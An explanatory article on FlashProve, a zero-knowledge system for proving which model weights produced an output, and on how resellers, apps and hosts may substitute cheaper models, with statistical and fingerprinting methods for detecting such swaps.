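# FlashProve: Anthropic's system for proving which AI model produced an output

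## What Anthropic released

FlashProve is a research prototype that lets the provider of an AI language model prove that an answer came from one fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, without revealing them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it as open-source software in early November 2026. Anthropic's research post, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is dated 2 November, and the company announced it on X on 3 November. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) dates the technical report to 2 November and the code release to early on 4 November in Beijing, still 3 November in Europe and the Americas.

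The post has eight authors and was published under the name of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of the most advanced models. Only Roy Rinberg and Alex Allain list Anthropic as their affiliation. Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Guy Weissenberg are at EPFL, the Swiss federal university of technology in Lausanne, and Chiesa is also at StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains. Miranda Christ is at MIT. Ben Mayer, also of MIT, and Rahul Dalal, of the proof-software company Succinct, took part through Anthropic's fellowship programmes. The blockchain connection has a technical basis. Razzaq (2026) points out in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve's proofs belong to the same family as those behind Starknet, a blockchain network.

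A person who uses a hosted model cannot check which model wrote the reply. A service that routes requests between models could substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker could alter the reply in transit. With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one exact set of weights. It can then attach a proof to an answer showing that those weights produced it, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short proof sent in one message that shows a computation is correct and reveals nothing about its secret inputs. Anthropic calls the combination of answer and proof provable inference. The company tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta. A single Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs for about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, using 70 to 95 times the chip time of running the model alone.

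### Contents, licence and status

The code is on GitHub. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes three programs in the repository. The prover makes the proofs, and a fast verifier in C++ is meant for everyday checking. There is also a slow verifier in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The team offers it as a reference against which to compare the fast one.

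Alongside the programs, Anthropic published formal proofs, also in Lean, that the protocol has three properties: completeness (an honest provider's proof passes the check), soundness (a false statement passes with only negligible probability) and zero-knowledge (a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement). These formal proofs matter more than they would in most software releases because Claude helped build the system. A protocol specification sets out what the prover and verifier compute and exchange, and the research post links to a separate technical report. The repository also has a performance guide and an interactive visualiser for reading the Lean statements.

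The code is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including in commercial products, if they keep the licence and copyright notices. The release does not include model weights, so anyone who wants to repeat the tests has to download Llama 4 Maverick from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and accept Meta's licence.

Anthropic marks the repository as not maintained, so a company that built on it could not count on bug fixes. In its research post, Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Press coverage named no laboratory with plans to deploy the system.

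Work published later in November does not change that status, but it helps describe the system. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a rival proof system from the company MoonMath.ai and compares it in detail with FlashProve, then at version 0.16.0. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes a design that would leave a provider's serving software unchanged. Despite its name, FlashProve-Next is by an independent researcher, not Anthropic. On 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, wrote that the technical tools for verifying an international AI agreement are not ready to deploy. David disclaims expertise and is writing about the whole class of tools, so this is weak evidence about FlashProve in particular, but it agrees with what Anthropic wrote about its own system.

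### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very long calculation with two inputs. One is the user's text, turned into numbers. The other is the model's weights, which are set by training and stay the same until the developer trains the model again. Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion weights, usually called parameters when counted. Two models with the same design can answer the same question differently because their weights differ, so FlashProve ties an answer to weights rather than to a product name.

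The model takes in and produces text as tokens. A common English word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rare word or unusual surname may take several. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request (about 750 English words, or a page or two).

Running a trained model on an input is called inference. In ordinary use, the model writes one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the longer text. In an example from vLLM (2026), a project that makes widely used software for running models, a four-token answer takes four runs, one after another. The first run takes the user's text and produces token one, the second takes the user's text plus token one and produces token two, and so on.

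Each run produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Qwen2.5, one of the models in Solberg's tests, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Software then picks one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the scores give "Paris" a probability of 90% and "located" 4%. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, here "Paris". Most chatbots instead pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

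According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof shows only that, for a given stretch of text, the next token is the one the committed model scores highest. Choosing tokens this way, called greedy decoding, is convenient for proofs because there is exactly one correct next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Pogorelec describes a proof that one specific model generated one specific reply, which fits the optional setting better than the default.

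A language model writes one token at a time, but it can process a text that already exists in a single pass, called prefill. A 1,000-token contract pasted into a chatbot takes one pass, while writing a 1,000-token summary of it takes a thousand. FlashProve makes its proofs after the answer has been written, so it can process the question and answer together using prefill. It can also handle many requests in one batch.

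Weights also take up a lot of memory. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, so Maverick's weights take up roughly 800 gigabytes. Quantization means storing these numbers, or computing with them, at lower precision. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, up to a scaling factor shared with neighbouring weights, and Maverick shrinks to roughly 200 gigabytes. The rounding makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its output.

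Anthropic's tests used a 4-bit copy of Maverick that a third party had released. FlashProve also replaces the usual floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result every time, whereas floating-point results can shift slightly with the order of the additions. With both changes, the top-scoring token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Solberg takes these figures from FlashProve's own documentation and notes that the documentation gives no results on task benchmarks, so it is unknown how much the differences affect the quality of answers.

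Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a few of its parts, called experts, for each token. A small component called the router scores the experts and sends each token to the best-scoring ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, another model that Solberg tested, every layer has 128 experts and each token passes through 8 of them. A single token in Maverick uses 16.15 billion of the model's 400.7 billion parameters, about 4%. This matters to FlashProve because the prover's work grows with the number of parameters a token uses, not with the total.

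### Access to models, and open and closed weights

Few people run a model of this size themselves. They use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the provider's servers and get text back. A travel company's booking assistant, for example, may send every customer question to another company's model. The travel company sees only the questions and the answers. Song's examples of what a provider could switch to behind an API include a smaller model at busy times and a more heavily quantized copy. Either would save the provider money.

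Meta lets people download the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models closed as trade secrets. A sceptical customer can in principle rerun a model with open weights and compare the results, which isn't possible with closed weights. Most customers lack the hardware, though, since the ordinary installation of Maverick that Anthropic used for comparison ran on eight H100 chips.

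FlashProve has the zero-knowledge property so that a provider with closed weights can use it without revealing them to customers. Solberg's Sable, which lacks the property, would leak closed weights after about 20,000 proofs and is meant for open models. Anthropic tested FlashProve on an open model, so outsiders can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

### The prover, the verifier and the commitment

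Suppose a law firm pays a provider for access to a model called M, whose weights are secret. Before taking on customers, the provider runs a program over M's weights and publishes the result, called a commitment, on its website. The provider cannot later find a different set of weights that matches the commitment, and nobody can recover the weights from it. The firm downloads the commitment and keeps a copy.

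Some weeks later, the firm sends M a short contract through the API and asks whether it contains a termination clause. The answer is "Yes". A lot of money depends on this answer, so the firm asks for a proof. The provider, acting as the prover, feeds the contract, the question, the answer and the secret weights into FlashProve and sends the firm the resulting proof. The firm, acting as the verifier, gives its checking program the commitment, the text it sent, the answer and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects the proof. The firm never sees the weights and does not have to run M.

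Suppose the provider was short of chips and passed the question to a smaller model, which answered "No" where M would have answered "Yes". The provider cannot make a valid proof for "No", because the weights behind the published fingerprint do not produce that answer, and a forged proof has only a negligible chance of passing. The firm would also notice if the provider swapped in the smaller model's fingerprint, because it has kept its copy of the original.

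Others could take the firm's place as verifier. Like a customer, an outside evaluator that tested M in the spring cannot tell whether the model now in service is the one it tested. If it had checked proofs against the published commitment during its tests, it could ask for new proofs in the autumn and check them against the same commitment.

In one respect, the fingerprint comparison fits Sable better than FlashProve. Sable's commitment is a plain value that anyone with a copy of an open model can recompute, much as anyone can take a second print from the same finger. FlashProve uses a hiding commitment, designed to reveal nothing about the weights, and this limits how many batches of requests each commitment can cover. Solberg gives the maximum as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, the size Anthropic used for its headline speed.

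## How a user can get an answer from a different model than the one named

A question typed into a booking assistant may pass through several companies before it reaches a model. Suppose a customer of the travel company mentioned earlier asks whether a fare is refundable. The assistant sends the question to a relay, which forwards it to a hosting company that runs the model. The answer comes back the same way, labeled with a model name that the customer can't confirm.

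### The route of a request

The user picks a model from a menu in the app, and the app writes the chosen name into the request. Many apps charge a flat monthly fee but pay for their models by the token, so they keep more of the fee when they send a question to a cheaper model.

Some apps buy directly from the company that made the model. Others use a relay, also called a router or gateway, which *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes as a single API in front of many models and hosts. The customer names a model in each request, and the relay decides where to send it. A relay that picks a cheaper model can keep the difference in price. OpenRouter, a large relay, discloses its routing. Other resellers don't, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them "shadow APIs". They sell access to closed models on their own credentials, often in countries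 that the maker does not serve, and do not document where the requests go. Of the 17 that the paper identified, 15 were run by individuals who gave no transparent information about their identity, and only one had a valid company registration.

The hosting company owns or rents the chips that run the model. For a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2, the host is Anthropic or one of its cloud partners, but anyone with enough hardware can host a model with open weights. A host saves money by using less memory and chip time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a host that advertises the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but runs the 70-billion-parameter version instead. At 16 bits per weight, the larger version's weights take up about 810 gigabytes and need eleven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while the smaller version's weights fit on two.

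The maker can also change the model itself, by retraining it or by putting a newer version behind an old name.

An intruder at any of these companies could rewrite an answer before it is passed on, because encryption normally protects the text only between one company and the next, and each company handles it in readable form. In a coding assistant's reply, the intruder might add a line that downloads malicious software. Anthropic gives such tampering as one reason for wanting proofs.

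### Which changes are deception

A seller can deceive customers by charging for one model and running a cheaper one on some or all requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a test for dishonest sellers, assumes the seller uses the cheaper model with a fixed probability on each request and the named model otherwise. A low probability still saves money, and the substitution is hard to detect because most answers come from the named model.

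Quantized copies are harder to judge because there is no agreed precision below which a model stops being the same model. Some hosts on OpenRouter declare their precision, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used hosts that offered the same model at different declared precisions as test cases. A customer who chooses a declared 4-bit copy gets what was promised, but can't make that choice if the host doesn't disclose the precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* says an undisclosed substitution may be benign in intent but still breaches the implicit contract with the user. The operator of a gateway called Glama made a harsher accusation in *Kimi vendor verifier*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. The operator said they had removed all outside hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization", but named no host and gave no measurements.

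A fallback is a switch to another model when the chosen one is overloaded or returns an error. Most users would probably accept a fallback if the app told them. It becomes a hidden substitution when the app keeps showing the original model's name.

Makers often update the model behind a product name without announcing it. "GPT-5", for example, is a product name, and "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is one dated version of it. Moving the name to a newer version may well improve the service, but anyone who tested the old version then has results for a model that customers no longer get. Whether this is deceptive depends on what the maker promised.

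A seller can also run the right weights badly, for instance by cutting how much the model reasons before it answers. This is not model substitution, but it may look the same to the customer.

### What a reseller gains

Published prices can be used to estimate the incentive to substitute a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, dates these prices to 9 November. *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, by Oz, cites Anthropic's price list for Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's small, fast model, which costs $1 and $5. Fable therefore costs eight times as much for both input and output. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 12 cents on Fable and 1.5 cents on Haiku.

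Resellers often charge less than a model's maker. EvoLink's *Claude Fable 5 API Pricing* (2026) advertised the earlier Fable 5 in July at 10% below Anthropic's list price. There is no evidence that EvoLink swaps models, and a reseller may have negotiated a bulk discount. But a hypothetical reseller that paid list price and sold Fable 5.2 at 10% off would collect 10.8 cents for the request above and lose 1.2 cents if it used Fable 5.2. Secretly sending a request to Haiku instead would save 10.5 cents, so the reseller would break even by replacing about 11% of requests.

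| Share of requests sent to Haiku 4.5 | Cost per million requests | Profit or loss on sales of $108,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $120,000 | −$12,000 |
| 10% | $109,500 | −$1,500 |
| 20% | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 50% | $67,500 | $40,500 |
| 100% | $15,000 | $93,000 |

Some discounts are much deeper. ModelCompare's *Claude Fable 5* listed a seller of Fable 5 at $3 and $18.50, when Anthropic charged $10 and $50. A seller that paid list price would have to answer three quarters of these requests with Haiku to break even. Again, the price alone doesn't prove that the seller is switching models, since it might have cheap credits or be losing money to attract customers.

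A normal price doesn't prove that the model is genuine either. Zhang and colleagues bought access from three of the shadow APIs between September and December 2025 and compared the answers with those of known models. One reseller charged OpenAI's own rate for GPT-5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. In the oddest case, a reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the answers resembled those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so saving money on the model can't be the whole explanation.

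Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings, and 11 failed this identity check. They call it a "deceptive model claim" when a seller offers one model and the answers match another. They add that a match is only probabilistic evidence of which model ran and does not establish what the seller intended. They did not contact the resellers, because a warning might have changed what the resellers served.

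### Complaints against apps

The clearest case involving an app is Perplexity, an AI search engine whose paying subscribers can choose among models from several companies. In early November 2025, subscribers who had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 accused the company of secretly using a cheaper model. Most of this account comes from remio's *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, a software vendor's blog article that relies on Reddit posts. Users complained that the answers had become more generic. Some inspected the traffic between their browsers and Perplexity's servers and, according to another remio article, often found "Haiku" as the model name after choosing Sonnet. Haiku 4.5 costs about a third as much as Sonnet 4.5.

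Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied that the company sometimes falls back to another model during peak demand, after an error, or to prevent fraud when an account has been used heavily. He said the fault was in the icon under the answer, which showed the wrong model in these cases, and that the company had fixed it. Perplexity therefore accepted the main factual point, that some users received answers from a model other than the one shown, but its motive remains in dispute. Users also asked for a way to switch the fallback off. According to remio, Srinivas promised to experiment with more informative banners but did not commit to ending the fallbacks.

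Earlier in 2025, Perplexity faced a weaker version of the same charge. A Reddit post claimed that the company was in financial trouble, and heise's *Perplexity CEO denies rumors of financial bottlenecks and IPO* reports a related suspicion that its automatic mode was sending questions to cheaper models. Srinivas denied that saving money was the reason. Techzine reports that he said too many buttons and menus would confuse people, so the software should decide whether a question needs a quick answer or longer research. Routing is disclosed when the mode is labeled automatic, even if the user would have preferred to choose the model.

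The evidence against Cursor, a popular coding tool, is much weaker. In a post on its forum, *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a user who had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on the model's answers to questions about its identity and knowledge cutoff. Another user reported asking Claude Haiku 4.5 the same question directly through Anthropic's API and also being told that it was Sonnet 3.5. A later reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said, "No we do not serve different models." Models often get their own names wrong because they draw on training text written before their release, so the complaint gives almost no reason to think that Cursor switched models.

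Users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, have raised similar suspicions. In *Model Mismatch*, a subscriber suspected that a Gemini model was answering under the name Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because of how the model identified itself. In *How can we verify which model Antigravity actually used*, another user asked whether the tool ever falls back to another model, and where it would show this. Neither post proves that a swap occurred.

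### Complaints against model makers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu and added a picker that chose a model for each question. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who believed the picker was sending all their questions to cheaper and less capable models. Because the change was public, it was routing rather than substitution, but users could not see which model the picker had chosen.

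Users have also complained about Anthropic's models. In September 2025 the company acknowledged that bugs had lowered the quality of some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. One bug affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the statement on his blog. According to him, the company also wrote that "we never intentionally degrade model quality" because of demand, which he presents as a direct answer to accusations of cost-cutting. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that many developers and heavy users found Claude worse at following instructions and more prone to mistakes, and that people online were speculating about the company's motives and its capacity to serve new customers. Neither episode is evidence of a different model, since a bug in the serving software can lower the quality of answers from the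 right weights.

A provider can also serve the right model but record its use under another model's name. On 24 November 2025, some customers' use of Sonnet counted against their limits as use of Opus, a more expensive model. According to Anthropic's *Model usage attribution issues* (2025), the company dealt with the fault within about an hour and a half and reset everyone's limits.

Another kind of fallback is presented as a safety measure. According to fable5ai's unofficial price guide, *Fable 5 Pricing + Cost Calculator*, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 when a filter flags a request, for example one about cybersecurity or biology. Romão, in *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*, claims that this happens silently on 5% of queries and that the customer still pays the Fable price. The 5% figure is unconfirmed, and Romão works for CostLens, a company that tracks spending on AI models.

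### Moonshot's checks of outside hosts

When a model's weights are open, many companies can offer the same model and run it differently. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes its weights and also sells access through its own API. In 2025 it released a public test for outside hosts, the K2 Vendor Verifier, because performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025).

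Moonshot later found that many of the bad results came from hosts and testers using the wrong decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model, explains that the company responded by holding two of these settings at fixed values in its own API. These were temperature, which sets how random the choice is, and top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens. But the settings did not explain all the bad results. On one benchmark, an outside host's results differed starkly from those of Moonshot's own service, and tests of other hosts showed that such differences were widespread. Moonshot's test suite now includes a long mathematics exam, partly because long answers reveal damage from quantization that doesn't show in short ones.

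None of this shows that the hosts were cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how an honest host can fail. Its author wanted to match Moonshot's own results on tool calls, the structured messages with which a model operates other software. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API had made 1,286 tool calls, all in the correct format. The author loaded the published weights into vLLM and called the first results "broken". A customer of such a host might reasonably have suspected that it was running a cheaper model. Moonshot now works with vLLM and similar projects to fix faults at the source, and gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before serving customers.

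### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, the model on which Anthropic later tested FlashProve, in April 2025. Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, but said that the score came from "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the score put Meta in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people thought that the version tested on LMArena was the one they could download.

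The model Meta entered on LMArena was different from the one it released for download. On 8 April LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference. In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena announced stricter rules and the release of more than 2,000 comparisons for public inspection. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoji. AiNews reports that when LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below several older competitors, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

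Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. According to Neowin, a Meta executive also denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark scores. Despite its headline, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Meta had not pointed out that the freely available model would score differently, and whether it meant to mislead is still a matter of opinion. With provable inference, LMArena could have asked for proofs against a commitment to the downloadable weights, and the experimental version could not have produced valid ones.

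### Who bears the cost

Customers may pay for quality that they don't receive, and in some uses the harm isn't only financial. On a set of medical exam questions, Zhang and colleagues measured 84% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. One question concerned a patient in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that is not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. Google's API gave the correct answer in all three runs, and the resellers gave the same wrong one every time. The resellers' answers still resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash in the identity check. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced, in which case the problem would be bad settings rather than a swapped model. Price did not predict how far accuracy fell across the 24 offerings, although that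 is a small sample.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a swap can make safety evaluators' results invalid. The official model can appear either safer or less safe than it is. In one test of attempts to trick Gemini 2.5 Flash into giving harmful answers, the resellers' versions scored about 0.67 for harmfulness and Google's own scored 0.90, so an evaluator who had used a reseller would have underestimated the official model's harmfulness.

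Academic researchers face the same problem, often without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues found the 17 resellers' addresses in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and others do not sell access directly, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat their use of resellers as misconduct. They calculate that if 30% of the papers had to be redone, a share assumed for illustration, the direct cost would be between $115,000 and $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. The estimate leaves out later work that builds on the results, and papers that used the most popular reseller had more than 5,900 citations by December 2025.

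Model makers lose sales to resellers and get blamed for answers their models did not produce. Moonshot worries that users will mistake a host's engineering faults for defects in the model and stop trusting open models altogether. Its remedy is a set of checks, and a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. An honest company also has little defence against a false accusation. Cursor could tell its users that it had not switched their models, but it could not prove it.

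## What the answers alone reveal about the model

An outsider who suspects that a provider has swapped models can usually examine only the service's answers. Since 2024, several research groups have developed ways to identify a model from its answers. These methods are good at catching a provider that uses a clearly different model for every answer, but they are much less reliable at detecting subtler changes.

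### Asking the model its name

The complaints about Cursor and Antigravity rested partly on the model's answers when users asked what it was. A model may repeat a name from its training text, or take one from the system prompt, the instructions that an app or relay puts before the user's question. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. When Tian added a system prompt of the kind a relay might use, every substitute model gave the name of the model the customer had ordered.

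Even a correct answer is usually too vague to help. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, researchers at Berkeley asked several open models and their quantized copies identity questions, 500 times each. The models gave their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A customer who paid for the 405-billion-parameter Llama but got the 70-billion-parameter one would probably still be told "Llama".

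### Benchmark scores and identifying questions

An auditor can also test the service on questions with known answers and compare its score with the named model's. This works if the substitute is much weaker and the questions are hard enough to show it. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose answers resembled those of one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini". On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%, so an auditor who used only those questions would not have noticed a difference. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

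Quantized copies are even harder to detect this way. The Berkeley team measured 78.2% for Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 77.8% for an 8-bit copy. On GPQA, the 8-bit copy scored higher than the original, 33.2% to 29.6%. A low score is also ambiguous, because a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame the score on it.

Fingerprinting considers how the answers are written as well as whether they are right. The auditor collects answers from many known models, then finds the model whose answers are most like the service's. LLMmap, which Zhang and colleagues used for their identity checks, sends a fixed set of questions and measures how much the answers differ from those of each model in its database. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, about facts that one model recalls and another does not. Its test caught all 155 substitutions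 that would have made economic sense for a relay, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services.

Some of the best identifying questions are trivial. Language models are bad at picking at random, and different models tend to give different answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Bruckner reports an equal error rate (the error rate when false alarms and misses are equally common) of 7.3% with the full set of questions and below 11% with roughly a hundred queries, each producing one token of output.

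### A two-sample test with numbers

Auditors need statistical tests even when the weights are open, because running the model themselves with greedy decoding may not reproduce the service's text. The Berkeley team tried this with 100 prompts and two open models, and the hosting companies' outputs never exactly matched those from the team's own machines. Differences in chips and software can change a token, which then changes the rest of the answer.

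A two-sample test compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a trusted source of the same model, to see whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The trusted source can be the maker's own API or, for an open model, a copy the auditor runs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced this framing for language models in *Model Equality Testing*. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* has a version simple enough to do by hand, which uses questions with a short list of possible answers.

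Suppose an auditor asks both sources to pick blue, red or green, 50 times each, and gets these invented results:

| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Service | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| Expected from each if the model is the same | 24 | 17.5 | 8.5 |

The bottom row is the average of the two rows above it. For each of the six observed counts, the auditor takes the difference from the expected count, squares it and divides by the expected count. The sum is Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

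χ² = 2 × (6²/24 + 2.5²/17.5 + 3.5²/8.5) ≈ 6.60

The factor of 2 is there because both rows differ from the expected counts by the same amounts. With three possible answers, an honest service would score above 5.99 by chance in 5% of audits. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore sets the threshold at 5.99 and flags this service, which scored 6.60. The p-value, the chance that an honest service would score at least that high, is about 3.7%. The chance that this particular service is honest is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common cheating is.

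The chance of a miss depends on how different the two models are. Suppose the real model picks blue, red and green 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the substitute picks them 36%, 40% and 24% of the time. With 50 answers from each source, the test would miss the substitute in about 37% of audits. Doubling the number of answers would cut the miss rate to about 9% and leave the false-alarm rate at 5%. Lowering the threshold would also reduce misses, but it would cause more false alarms.

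The published test uses five such questions, two in Chinese and three in English. For each question, it compares 50 new answers with 1,000 stored answers from the trusted source. It converts each question's p-value to tan[π(½ − p)], averages the five results and converts the average back to a p-value. A very small p-value becomes a very large number, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four questions had given p-values of 0.40, 0.62, 0.008 and 0.25, the combined p-value would be about 0.032, still low enough to flag the service.

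The researchers tried this on 16 current models, substituting each one for each of the others, for a total of 240 pairs. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 for GLM-5.3, and even there the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four models they studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was correct in more than 99.5% of audits.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues designed their test for ordinary text, so that customers could run it on the tasks they care about. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so the test can't rely on counting how often each answer appears. Instead, it counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It does this for pairs of answers from the trusted copy, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, mixed pairs should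 match about as often as the others.

The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average number of matches between pairs within the first group, plus the same average for the second group, minus twice the average for mixed pairs. Averages of 12, 14 and 9 would give 12 + 14 − 18 = 8, while two batches from the same model would give a value near zero. To find the threshold, the auditor can shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recompute the statistic, repeating this many times. The service fails the test if the statistic for the original groups is higher than 95% of the shuffled values.

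In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test caught quantized and watermarked copies of five open models with a median success rate of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own model's text.) The test caught all swaps between unrelated models, but only about 75% of swaps between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

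### Audits of hosts and resellers

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints, where each endpoint is one model at one provider. These covered four Llama models and nine companies. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, repeated each test ten times, and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy in at least half of the repeats. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and several of Amazon's failed. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

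Quantization or a badly implemented setting could also cause a failure, so a failure does not show that the company ran another model. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten unnamed commercial gateways. They wrote 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events, trained a classifier for each of 24 models on answers from the makers' own APIs, and asked each gateway every question five times. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers on OpenAI's API. On the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97% and was below 75% on four. A gateway's hidden instructions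 could explain some of the shortfall, because the classifier relies partly on the length and format of answers, but a share as low as 13% is hard to explain that way.

Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 24 reseller offerings failed their identity check. They also ran Gao and colleagues' equality test on the same resellers, and it found a difference from the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons. The result often depended on the questions used. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test on questions from the mathematics contest, although their accuracy on medical questions had fallen by more than half.

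To check how reliable these results are, Zhang and colleagues set up six services of their own, three honest and three that secretly ran another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of trials and missed the dishonest ones in 5%. For the equality test, these rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. Even low error rates matter when most services are honest. Among 1,000 services of which 100 are dishonest, the equality test would flag about 81 dishonest services and 42 honest ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

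### Where the tests fail

Mild quantization is hard to detect. When the Berkeley team trained text classifiers to tell four open models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy stayed near 50%, about chance. The team also tried the equality test on smaller models and caught quantization less than 20% of the time, far below the rate Gao and colleagues reported. Both groups used short continuations of Wikipedia text, and it isn't clear why their results differ so much.

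A provider can also make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the substitute. In the colour example, if one request in five went to the substitute, the test would flag the service in about 7% of audits, barely more often than it would flag an honest one. The Berkeley team found in practice that, at 20% substitution, the equality test did no better than its false-alarm rate. More queries make rare substitution easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that, in tests of commercial models, it typically took about 8 queries to distinguish a service that replaced 40% of answers from an honest one, and about 64 for a service that replaced 5%. For closely related models, the number of queries needed rises faster, roughly quadrupling each time the share of replaced answers halves. At 30% substitution, the paper's full audit of 80 queries caught 85%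 of cases, but this figure leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too alike to test reliably.

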